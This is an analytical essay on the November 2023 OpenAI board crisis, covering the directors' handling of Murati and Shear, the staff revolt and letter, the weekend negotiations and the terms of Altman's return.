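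Shear soon found that he still had doubts. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. What they had told him on Sunday had therefore persuaded him to accept the job, but he needed more to keep defending their decision. His threat was serious, because a third vacancy in less than a week would have left the directors with almost no chance of finding anyone else. They had Sutskever's memo and their own records, and they knew by then that they had lost Murati by staying silent. It is hard to see why they did not show Shear the written evidence before he started, under whatever promise of confidentiality they needed.

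Shear spent most of his time in office helping to settle the dispute. One person quoted by Today in the Markets said he played "a key role" in the final talks. When the parties agreed on Altman's return, Shear wrote in a post reproduced by Fortune (2023) that he was "deeply pleased" after about 72 very intense hours of work. He said he had not known at the start what the right path would be, and called the agreement the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders".

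Shear inherited the conflict and mediated it well, helping to end it before the company broke up. But the directors had hired him to run OpenAI without Altman, and from the beginning he treated Altman's return as a possible outcome. They seem to have repeated the mistake they made with Murati by asking whether he would take the job but not whether he would stand by the decision to fire Altman.

### What the directors could have asked Murati

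With the papers signed, the directors had from Thursday evening until noon on Friday to find out what Murati would do. A conversation of an hour or two could have covered these questions:

- **Will you tell the staff tomorrow that you accept this decision?** If she hesitated, the directors would have known that they had a caretaker and no advocate.
- **May we say that you raised some of these problems yourself?** A refusal would have shown them that they needed a case built on their own experiences with Altman.
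- **What would make the decision legitimate in your eyes?** She might have asked for written reasons, an outside investigation or a call to Nadella, and the directors could have provided the first two before noon.
- **What will you do if the other executives demand Altman's return?** She knew these people well and could have warned the directors how likely it was.
- **Will you agree not to rehire Altman or Brockman without the board's consent?** The directors could have put this in the document that appointed her.

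These questions would probably have shown that Murati was reluctant to defend the decision and lacked information about it. They would not have shown how strongly the staff would react, which she may not have known either. She might also have sincerely answered yes to everything on Thursday and changed her mind on Saturday. McCauley's description of cold feet suggests something like this. But people find it harder to abandon an explicit promise, and a director who heard a weak or conditional answer would have known to look for a second candidate that night.

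### Whether anyone else could have done the job

No other insider looks like a much better choice. Sutskever had standing among researchers, but he had written the case against Altman and voted on it, so his appointment would have looked like a seizure of power. He also withdrew his support for the firing within three days because, as he testified in a passage quoted by Heath, he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Lightcap and Kwon opposed the directors from Friday on. Any senior employee would have had equity at stake and friends on Altman's side, and the two who had complained most about Altman both later asked for him back.

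An outsider with no shares in OpenAI and no history with Altman could have accepted the decision, read the evidence and explained it without having to protect a source or a friendship. But an outsider would have depended on the executives to run the company. Shear could not have released a model or dealt with an outage without them, and they could have made him powerless by refusing to cooperate.

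The directors could have named an outsider as interim chief executive on Friday and asked Murati to keep running research and products. She would not have had to defend a decision she disliked, and she would have had no power to rehire Altman. The outsider could have announced the independent investigation that afternoon, when it might have given undecided employees a reason to wait. Some executives would still have resented a stranger, and Murati might have resented being passed over, but she would have been asked to do only what she was willing to do.

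To line up an interim chief executive before the firing, the directors would have had to tell one more person about the plan, and a candidate who declined would still have known about it. They could have limited that risk by calling after the vote. Shear decided within a few hours on Sunday, with the company already in revolt. If the directors had called him or someone like him on Thursday evening, they could have had an answer before they spoke to Altman.

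## What executives and staff were told, and the revolt

Apart from Murati, OpenAI's executives had no time to prepare for the news. Brockman wrote on Friday evening that, as far as he knew, the rest of the management team found out shortly after he did, which would have been around 12:30 p.m. By then the announcement was on OpenAI's website or about to appear there, and employees wanted to know what had happened.

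Altman testified that he warned the directors on the noon call that a blog post would throw things into chaos and was "a terrible way to execute" the decision, Field and Lopatto report. They replied that it was too late to stop it. Altman has good reason to remember his own conduct on the call as sensible. The directors could hardly take advice from the man they were firing, but a communications adviser could have given them the same warning on Thursday.

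### Five explanations in three days

Sutskever took questions from staff at an impromptu all-hands meeting after the firing. At least two people asked him whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*. He answered that removing Altman had been necessary for OpenAI's mission, which led some employees to suspect that the board thought Altman was developing AI too fast. Platformer dates this answer to the next day, but he probably gave it at this meeting.

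On Friday afternoon, about 15 executives crowded into a conference room at OpenAI's offices, and the directors joined them by phone. "This is a coup," one employee shouted, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The executives wanted to know what Altman had lied about, but the directors would not tell them.

By Sunday night OpenAI's employees had five explanations to compare. The last comes from a statement by the board that Field quotes.

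| When | Who gave it | Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, about noon | The board | The public | Altman was not "consistently candid" with the directors |
| Friday afternoon | Sutskever | All staff | The removal would help ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Friday afternoon | The directors | About 15 executives | Altman had lied to the board, but they could not elaborate for legal reasons |
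| Saturday | Lightcap | All staff | There had been a "breakdown in communication" |
| Sunday | The board | Staff, then the public | Altman's "lack of transparency" had kept the board from supervising the company |

These explanations are compatible, because a chief executive who misleads his board is harder to supervise, and a board that cannot supervise him may fear for its mission. But nobody explained this connection to the staff that weekend or gave an example. An employee who heard an explanation about humanity on Friday and one about communication on Saturday could easily conclude that the directors were hiding the real reason or did not have one.

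Sutskever was also a poor choice to answer the question about a coup. He was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, and he had recently lost some of his responsibilities there, so some colleagues would suspect him of acting out of resentment. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had no jobs at the company to protect or improve. One of them could have said so in person and taken the questions.

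### Toner's remark about the company's destruction

In the meeting with the executives, Kwon told the directors that letting OpenAI collapse could not be their duty. Toner answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

In his deposition two years later, Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and thought she put it "even more directly than that". He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 he "definitely" did not.

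Toner gave her side to the Wall Street Journal in December 2023. She said a company lawyer had told her that the firing might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her duties if she did not resign at once, according to Robison's (2023) summary of the interview, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama* reports that she complained he had made staying on the board sound illegal, which she considered an "intimidation tactic". She reasoned that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition require the for-profit company, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She did not name the lawyer, but Kwon had made much the same argument and was responsible for legal matters, so she may well have meant him.

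The accounts agree that Toner said OpenAI's collapse "could" or "would" be consistent with its mission. They differ on which word she used and on what prompted her. Toner remembers a legal threat and Sutskever remembers executives afraid for their company, but both may be describing the same few minutes.

Her answer was sound as a legal argument, because directors with a duty to humanity cannot also have a duty to keep one company alive in all circumstances. Under its charter, OpenAI would "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

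But Toner's remark was the wrong answer for the people in the room, who had their jobs, their savings and years of work in OpenAI and wanted to know whether the directors cared if it survived. Overnight from Sunday to Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". Employees then repeated Toner's remark in the staff letter, so hundreds of people who had not been at the meeting read it without the legal argument behind it.

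A person familiar with the discussions called the standoff "a gigantic game of chicken" in Bajekal (2023), *CEO of the Year 2023*, a TIME profile of Altman. Seeming not to fear a collapse can help in a standoff, just as a driver who seems not to mind a crash can frighten the other into swerving. But this only works if the driver keeps going, and by Saturday morning two of the directors were on the phone to Altman asking him to help steady the company. Toner's remark had made people trust the directors less, and it gained them no leverage.

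Toner could also have told Kwon, truthfully, that the directors did not expect OpenAI to die and had fired Altman to make it stronger. That would have been a better answer, and she gave it to the Journal three weeks later.

### From the first resignations to the staff letter

Brockman quit within hours of the announcement, and so did "several other important employees", as Fortune put it the next day. One was Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher. He resigned that day even though Sutskever's memo to the directors had portrayed him as someone Altman treated badly. The memo accused Altman of telling Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

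Altman testified that he went to Brockman's house as people were quitting and tried to work out how to stabilise the company. But McCauley recalled that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Her account is second-hand, and she did not say who had received the calls. If the reports were right, Altman's side was talking to employees one by one from the start, and there is no sign that anyone was doing the same for the directors.

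The executives told the directors that they would all leave unless the board resigned on Friday night, but most of them stayed after that deadline passed. Altman's side then set a deadline of 10 a.m. on Sunday, which also passed. At one point, three people involved told TIME, the whole staff was threatening to quit within a few hours. By Sunday evening, the missed deadlines had led the directors to suspect that the threats were partly a bluff.

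Meanwhile, on Saturday, Altman posted "i love openai employees so much" on X, and Murati and dozens of others replied with coloured hearts. Field describes a campaign in which hundreds of employees posted hearts, many adding "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Posting a heart was easy and didn't commit anyone to resigning, but employees could see how many colleagues had done it. On Sunday night Shear went to OpenAI's offices and called an employee meeting. Only about a dozen people came, including Sutskever.

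Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it. In texts with Murati that night, he asked whether it was time to send it to the board, and she told him it "wouldn't matter". The exchange does not show that he wrote or organised the letter. The staff must have finished it after the board chose Shear on Sunday evening, because they complained in it that the directors had replaced Murati.

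At 4:30 on Monday morning a frightened employee woke D'Angelo by phone and told him the company would collapse unless he left the board within 30 minutes, and D'Angelo hung up. The employees' letter became public later that morning. They wrote that the way the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had "undermined our mission and company", and threatened to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and both men came back.

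### How many people signed

Published counts of signatures range from about 500 to more than 750, mostly because people kept signing. News reports early on Monday gave just over 500, about 65 percent of a staff of 770. Two days later, Fortune (2023) gave Monday's total as 700. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported "more than 700" of 770, or at least 91 percent. Particle News, a news aggregator, gives roughly 738, or 96 percent, which is consistent with Newton's report on Monday that more than 95 percent had signed. Field's figure of "more than 750" would be over 97 percent and also covers the following days.

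The size of the staff is also approximate. Some accounts put it at nearly 800, which would make the 738 signers about 92 percent. Either way, at least nine in ten employees had signed by Monday evening, and the rest were too few to run the company.

The employees who signed the letter wrote only that they might leave, and most never had to decide whether they meant it. Nobody knows how many would have stayed, gone to Microsoft, or taken jobs elsewhere if the directors had refused, but losing even a third of the researchers would have seriously damaged OpenAI.

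### Why they signed

Nobody seems to have surveyed the signatories about their reasons, and many must have had more than one. The order of events helps separate these motives, because some cannot explain what people did before Sunday night.

Loyalty to Altman or Brockman is the most likely reason that employees quit on Friday, since Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job and they may have been giving up a chance to sell shares. It is harder to say how widely that loyalty was shared. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return, which "underscores that he is an effective CEO". Their request is weak evidence of loyalty, because the leadership included Murati, who had been criticising his management for more than a year.

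**Staff were angry that the decision was not explained.** This anger also started on Friday, with the questions about a coup, and continued in the letter, where staff objected to the "process" of the firing. Murati gave the same reason under oath. The directors could have reduced this anger more easily than any other motive, because they had the explanation and chose not to give it.

**Fear of collapse.** Testimony supports this motive best. Sutskever testified at the trial that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified to the same fear. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed only because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

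All three gave their reasons years later, and they may have cited fear for the company because it is a more respectable motive than fear for their shares. Still, Campbell testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the old board's experience with safety. The four directors might have hoped to win over an employee with that concern, but she signed a letter demanding their resignation, so they could not assume that everyone who signed supported Altman.

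Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a pending tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's reporting. A person familiar with OpenAI's pay told TIME that the company gave its staff very generous equity by industry standards. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so for many employees the offer was a rare chance to turn their shares into cash. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* notes that the firing coincided with the offer.

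The evidence covers people's incentives but reveals little about what they thought. Few would testify that they had signed for the money, so the lack of such admissions means little. Sutskever had more at stake than almost anyone and still voted to dismiss Altman, but he is one person and an unusual one. In most cases, the evidence cannot separate financial motives from fear of collapse, since a collapse would have destroyed both the work and the shares. The share sale very probably mattered to a large part of the staff.

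The evidence that employees signed under pressure from colleagues is circumstantial. Employees could see who had posted hearts, senior names were at the top of the letter, and hardly anyone dared or wanted to be seen at Shear's meeting. Once most of a team has signed, not signing is also a public statement, so the last 200 signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the first 200.

**Microsoft's job offer.** Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a brain drain with ending the affair and describes Nadella's offer as a "blanket job guarantee". Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV. Nadella's offer came too late to explain Friday's resignations or the executives' threats, but it helps explain why the staff signed so quickly on Monday, hours after he announced it. Employees could now threaten to leave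 without risking unemployment or the end of the team.

The evidence suggests that loyal and angry people began the revolt, and that it spread to the rest once signing looked safer than staying out. An employee who didn't admire Altman could still have joined the revolt on Monday because they believed the others would leave.

### Why the size of a revolt is hard to predict

When people's decisions depend on what others do, small differences can have very large effects. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person in a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted.

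In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the person with threshold 0 acts first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people have now acted, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all ten have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join after seeing only one other, and the protest would end with a single participant. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. Even an observer who knew the general mood of both groups very well would have found them nearly identical and could not have predicted that only one would revolt.

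By the same arithmetic, an outside offer that makes acting a little less risky can turn a protest of one into a protest of ten. Suppose the offer lowers everyone's threshold by one in the group that stalled, except for the person already at 0. Two people now have a threshold of 1. They join the first, which makes three, and then everybody else follows.

The threshold model is an illustration, not evidence about OpenAI. Nobody measured the employees' thresholds, and employees also cared about which colleagues had signed, not just how many. The model shows only that staff could be nearly unanimous on Monday without having been so on Friday. Only 50 of them might have signed if a few prominent people had held back or if Nadella had waited a day.

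This gave the directors reason to distrust any single forecast of how the staff would react, including a hopeful one, and to prepare for a large revolt even if they thought it unlikely. It also gave them reason to concentrate on the people whom others would watch first, who on Friday afternoon were the 15 executives in the conference room and a handful of leading researchers.

### What the directors expected

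Hagey reports that Sutskever was astounded by the reaction because he "had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer". When a lawyer read him that sentence in his deposition, he said that he had not expected cheering, but that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He also said that he had not spoken to Hagey, so her version must rest on somebody else's impression of him. His own version is more believable, though he gave it two years later and it makes him look less naive. In either version, Sutskever did not expect the staff to object, although he was the only one of the four directors who worked with them every day.

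The others seem to have been more worried, but about people outside the company. According to TIME, the board expected pressure from investors and the press but misjudged the reaction inside OpenAI. It thought the executives were on its side because some had come to it with complaints. One person told Bloomberg that the directors had not expected so many employees to rally to Altman so quickly. The WilmerHale findings that OpenAI published are consistent with these accounts.

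Several facts that the directors knew by 16 November, or could easily have learned, should have worried them:

- The staff held a great deal of equity and were about to sell some of it at a high price.
- Altman was the public face of the company. Earlier that month he had presented to some 900 people at its first developer conference.
- The directors were going to demote Brockman on the same day, which gave a second popular founder a grievance.
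- OpenAI employees had left as a group before, to found Anthropic.
- Experienced AI researchers were scarce, so most of them could expect to find another job within days.

Other signs pointed towards calm, and the directors were not foolish to give them weight:

- Executives had complained about Altman in private. Toner said in her podcast interview that two of them had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied evidence, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*.
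- Employees had been arguing among themselves about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, as Victor and colleagues reported.
- Some people who had joined in the nonprofit years disliked the effect of equity on the company, according to TIME.
- Altman himself had said in June, at a Bloomberg conference, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

The complaints about Altman were the most important of the signs that reassured the directors, who read too much into them. People who were content with Altman had no reason to approach a director, so the board heard from an unrepresentative group. That group may also have been smaller than it looked, because the two executives Toner mentioned in her interview were quite possibly Sutskever and Murati, whose complaints the directors already had in the memo. Complaining about Altman also didn't necessarily mean wanting him fired.

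The directors reasonably took the complainants' fear of Altman as further evidence against him. They should also have seen it as a warning that their potential allies would probably keep quiet in public, at least until it was clear that Altman was not coming back. His admirers had nothing to fear from speaking up, so on Friday afternoon the directors could expect to hear loud opposition and very little support, whatever the true balance of opinion.

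A careful outsider with this information might have put the chance of several senior resignations at about 80 percent and the chance of an organised demand for Altman's return at perhaps 50 percent. The same person would probably have given no more than a 10 percent chance that nine in ten employees would threaten to leave within three days. These figures are rough guesses. The directors deserve some leeway for missing the scale and speed of the revolt, which were hard to foresee, but serious resistance was likely and they had no plan for it.

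The directors could also have improved their estimate without revealing anything. Field and Lopatto report that Toner testified the board had not even looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Asking for those files might have aroused suspicion, but asking for figures on the tender offer would not have, because directors normally take an interest in a large sale of their company's shares. They could have asked how many employees were taking part, how much a typical employee would receive, and when the money was due. They would have learned that almost everyone they needed on Monday had a financial reason to want the company undisturbed.

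### What they could have prepared

The directors could have scheduled a meeting with the senior team for the moment of the announcement, with at least one independent director in the room, most obviously D'Angelo, whose company is in the Bay Area. Instead, 15 shocked people sat together in one room while the directors spoke to them by phone. It would have been better to meet the executives in groups of three or four, where people can ask what they really want to know and it takes more courage to be the first to threaten to resign.

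The executives also needed something to do. Their teams were waiting for answers, and the directors could have given them a page of facts to pass on: who was in charge, which decisions Murati could take, when the next staff meeting would be, and whom to call about customers. There was urgent work, since some customers were already considering other suppliers and Google was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. That work and clear instructions would have left the executives less time to organise a protest, though they would not have held back anyone determined to get Altman back.

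The directors needed two or three incidents that they had witnessed themselves and that an executive could retell in a minute. The GPT-4 approvals were a good candidate. Many employees would have thought that episode too minor to fire somebody for, but they would then have been arguing about whether the decision was right, which would have been much better for the board than an argument about whether it had staged a coup.

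The directors also needed answers to predictable questions. If asked whether this was a coup, they could have quoted what Altman said in June about the board's power to fire him. They should have answered no when asked whether they would let the company die. Toner, a capable speaker, still gave a poor reply on Friday to a question that any of the directors could have foreseen. An hour of rehearsal with a lawyer playing an angry executive would probably have prevented that.

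The directors could not promise that the tender offer would go ahead, because the money belonged to Thrive and the other buyers. But they could have told employees on Friday that the board supported the sale, that the change of chief executive would not affect shares they already owned, and that the company would report by Monday evening on its talks with the buyers. If Thrive withdrew, they could have committed to looking for another buyer within a few months.

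Such a promise would have helped employees even if the share price had fallen. An employee who had planned to sell $2 million of shares at the $86 billion valuation would have received $1.6 million at a valuation a fifth lower, a painful loss but much smaller than losing all of it in a collapse. The directors said nothing about the sale, so employees had to guess what would happen, and the people most willing to speculate openly were investors who wanted Altman back.

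## Bargaining after the firing

The directors began discussing Altman's return less than a day after they fired him, and two days before the staff sent their letter. They kept negotiating until Tuesday night. Each side's strength depended mainly on what it could do if the talks failed. The directors could keep Altman out as long as somebody was willing to run the company without him. Altman could take people elsewhere, which became easier each day.

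### Saturday's offer to resign

D'Angelo and McCauley made the first move by calling Altman on Saturday morning. Field and Lopatto report that Altman testified he was "still very angry" and expected to "clean up a mess I didn't make", but was willing to come back under other conditions. The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) quotes one person who called him "ambivalent" and said he would want significant governance changes. A source close to Altman said the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him and Brockman return, but had then "waffled" and missed a 5 p.m. deadline after which many employees planned to quit.

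The directors had probably offered to resign on the condition that suitable people replaced them. *Five days of chaos*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, reports that they wanted successors who would check Altman's power and push for an independent investigation of his behaviour. On Sunday, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down, had so far refused to do so officially, and were vetting candidates for a new board. Altman's side described this as a broken promise, and because the directors published no conditions, employees read only that version.

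Both sides had poor alternatives on Saturday afternoon. Murati had told the directors that she would not go on, so they had nobody to run the company. Altman could start a new one, but he would have to find chips and build models from scratch. That evening, Nadella's plan for a Microsoft subsidiary largely solved both problems. The hearts that employees posted that night were also part of the bargaining. According to a source close to Altman in The Verge's *It’s the endgame for Sam Altman’s potential return to OpenAI* (2023), they were meant to show how many people would follow him to a new company.

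On a tense call after the firing, the directors also pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." People on the call described it to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman doesn't recall saying it but does not deny it. An admission would have helped the directors justify the firing in public. Without one, they could only look for other people to supervise him.

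### Sunday's talks and the choice of Shear

By midday on Sunday Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's offices, and Altman had set a 5 p.m. deadline, as he had the day before. The two sides had not agreed on who would sit on a new board or what its role would be, according to Chang and colleagues. Several people told them that Taylor would join the board, and some thought a Microsoft executive might. Nadella was leading the talks between the directors, the executives and the investors, although he had privately offered Altman a new company the night before.

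D'Angelo was looking for a board that both Altman and the other directors could accept. That evening Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". It is unclear from Field's description of the messages whom D'Angelo had in mind. Plan B was presumably the move to Microsoft, which Nadella announced just before midnight.

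In the same exchange Altman wrote that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", and worried that the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. This suggested a different deal, in which Altman would leave for good and ask the staff to stay, and OpenAI would promise not to sue him. The removal could have lasted only under such a settlement. Altman may not have meant the offer, since he already had one from Microsoft, and employees might have followed him anyway. But it was worth asking him, and there is no sign that the directors did.

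Once Shear accepted the job, the directors again had an alternative to Altman. They appointed Shear and issued a statement calling Altman's dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Altman asked Murati why, in that case, the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

He had an interest in making the directors look inconsistent, but the question was fair. Negotiators often look for an alternative while they talk, and the directors would have been reckless not to. But they had taken two public positions that undermined each other. If Altman could come back under a new board, employees had reason to doubt that the firing had been necessary, and anyone considering his job had reason to expect to lose it within days. After the directors chose Shear, Altman's side could dismiss the weekend's talks as stalling. By Tuesday the directors were negotiating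 Altman's return again, two days after they had ruled it out.

From Saturday on, the directors could have said that the dismissal stood, that the search for a successor would continue, and that a new independent board would decide whether Altman had any future at OpenAI. This seems close to what they wanted, and it would have let them talk to both Altman and Shear without contradicting themselves.

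### Why Sutskever changed sides

On Sunday night Sutskever was still working for the board. He invited the staff to meet Shear, according to Today in the Markets. A few hours later Nadella announced his offer. By early Monday Sutskever had signed the staff letter, and that morning he wrote on X that he deeply regretted taking part in Altman's removal, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had withdrawn his support for the firing because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He gave the same reason at the trial. "I felt like I put my life into it," he said, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He did not take back his complaints about Altman, and told the jury that a company whose executives lack correct information cannot easily reach "any grand goal". He also criticised the other directors for accepting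 "legal advice that wasn't very good".

His explanation fits the timing, because the danger to the company had grown enormously overnight while nothing new had emerged in Altman's favour. His shares are harder to rule out as a motive. His vote on Thursday had put the same $4 billion or so at risk, but he had not expected the staff to feel strongly, so he may not have seen the risk then. He had also learned over the weekend that the other directors were willing to discuss a merger with Anthropic, an idea he hated.

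### Three votes against one

The four directors had removed Altman and Brockman from the board, so the three independent directors outvoted Sutskever after he changed sides. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* describes the board as split 3–3 at that point, which would have been right if Altman and Brockman had still been directors.

| Situation | For keeping Altman out | For his return | Result |
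|---|---|---|---|
| All six directors, 16 November | 4 | 2 | Altman can be dismissed |
| After Altman and Brockman lose their seats | 4 | 0 | Altman stays out |
| After Sutskever changes sides, 20 November | 3 | 1 | Altman stays out |
| If D'Angelo had changed sides too | 2 | 2 | Deadlock, so Altman stays out |
| If the three had removed Sutskever and D'Angelo had then changed sides | 2 | 1 | Altman stays out |

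Sutskever's reversal made it harder for the other directors to act quickly. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could no longer decide anything in writing without his signature, and the 48 hours' notice required for a meeting would have delayed an ordinary resolution until Wednesday.

They could have gotten around this with the method the four directors had probably used on Thursday. Acting as members of the corporation, three of the four could have removed Sutskever in writing without notice, then signed board decisions among themselves. They could also have elected new directors to the empty seats. They apparently did neither, since TIME reported that Sutskever would give up his seat as part of the settlement.

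Formally, Toner and McCauley could have blocked Altman's return even without D'Angelo. But they could not make employees stay, and without Sutskever they had no ally left among OpenAI's senior staff. Sutskever's signature on the employees' letter also gave hesitant colleagues a reason to sign, because the director who had worked most closely with Altman now wanted him back.

At first the pressure made the three more stubborn. According to Deccan Herald, they were appalled that Altman and his allies were encouraging a mutiny, and wondered whether it was illegal, since employees had obligations to the company, not to its chief executive. They also worried that Altman had been raising money for personal interests, such as a drug development startup, while raising money for OpenAI.

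Some investors considered suing the board. An employee of one venture firm told Today in the Markets that the threat of a lawsuit "helped them come to the table". That is doubtful, because the directors had been negotiating since Saturday, and investors would have struggled to sue a board whose duty was to humanity. Microsoft's preparations to hire OpenAI's staff probably mattered more. Its employees were starting to prepare offer letters and line up immigration lawyers for staff on work visas, which made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to carry out their threat to leave.

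### Microsoft's opinion of the candidates

By Tuesday neither side liked its alternative to a deal. The directors had an interim chief executive who was threatening to resign and a staff that was ready to leave. Altman could run a lab at Microsoft, and he testified that the research and the easier life had tempted him, but he wanted OpenAI back. Nadella preferred not to spend about $25 billion hiring OpenAI's staff. Thanksgiving was two days away, and everyone wanted to finish before then.

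The three directors spent most of the day on video calls about possible board members and spoke to Nadella several times. Altman meanwhile consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. At one point he hoped for a board of five, and Nadella asked whether the plan was still Summers, one other person "and you three". This wording, which GeekWire quotes, suggests Nadella expected Altman to have a seat.

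The court first released these messages with most of the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* later identified them. Altman asked about someone who was evidently Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella wrote "No", and Scott added "Strong strong no". Scott favored Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist and former video game executive, until Nadella mentioned that Gordon had ties to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their connections with Microsoft's competitors. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people. Only one of them, former Gates Foundation head Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board, in 2024.

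Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board. Nadella replied that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. The messages partly support both accounts. None of the people Microsoft suggested joined the first board, and Altman still wanted to accept Summers after Smith called him "so mercurial" and too risky. But Altman also asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it", and Nadella asked to phone Summers that night. Altman was evidently unwilling to settle on a board that Microsoft opposed.

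Microsoft had an understandable reason to keep people close to Google and Amazon away from its plans. But the new board would have to supervise OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and a director who knew the cloud business from a competitor's side could have been very good at that. Nadella also suggested no one with a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

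The three board members finally agreed on were a compromise. D'Angelo came from the old board and had suggested Summers, whom the directors considered independent and experienced enough to stand up to Altman. Altman told Microsoft that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this", so he seems to have regarded it as a real concession.

Taylor was closer to Altman. McCauley testified, in an extract published by Heath, that she doubted Taylor's ability to "make disinterested decisions", partly because Altman had previously proposed him for the board. Today in the Markets lists Taylor among those who rallied to Altman after the firing. Yet under the plan Altman described to Microsoft, Taylor would handle the investigation. Altman was therefore helping to choose who would supervise an inquiry into his conduct. The directors may have relied on Summers and D'Angelo to balance Taylor, but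 Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry without D'Angelo, who was one of its witnesses.

### The terms and how long they lasted

OpenAI's announcement on Tuesday night covered Altman's return and the new initial board. The full agreement has not been published, but press reports, including those in TIME, Today in the Markets and 9to5Mac, describe the other terms.

| Term | What became of it |
|---|---|
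| Altman returns as chief executive without a board seat | He rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Brockman returns to the company without a board seat | He is president again and was not on the nonprofit's board in May 2026 |
| Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board | Sutskever stayed at the company until 2024 |
| Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form a first board and choose a larger one | The board had seven members by March 2024; Summers resigned in November 2025 |
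| An outside inquiry examines the events | WilmerHale finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published only a summary |
| The corporate structure stays as it is | OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit now holds a minority stake |

Keeping Altman off the board was the directors' most visible gain, and it lasted less than four months. It is unclear how long they expected it to last. Today in the Markets reported "assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board", while OpenAI's announcement referred to an "initial board" and TIME wrote that he would not "immediately" retake his seat. The initial board's main task, according to a source cited in SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023), was to appoint a full board of up to nine people. If the assurance applied only until the full board was appointed, OpenAI kept to it.

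Gerut reported that Brockman rejoined the board in March too, but the announcement quoted in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* names only Altman and three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. None of the three was known for work on AI safety. The board gained that expertise later with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who now chairs its safety committee.

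The departing directors had made an inquiry a condition of leaving, according to Farrow in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. A respected firm carried it out, but there was no written report. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had been briefed orally. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that doubts about the inquiry might make another one necessary.

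D'Angelo's seat lasted longest, though it is hard to say what it achieved. In March 2024 Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". D'Angelo must therefore have agreed, less than four months after voting to fire Altman and demote Brockman.

Microsoft did well out of the settlement, as Meyer (2023) noted the next morning in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The company kept OpenAI as a partner without having to hire its staff. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*. Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* that Microsoft gave up that position in July 2024 as regulators took a closer interest.

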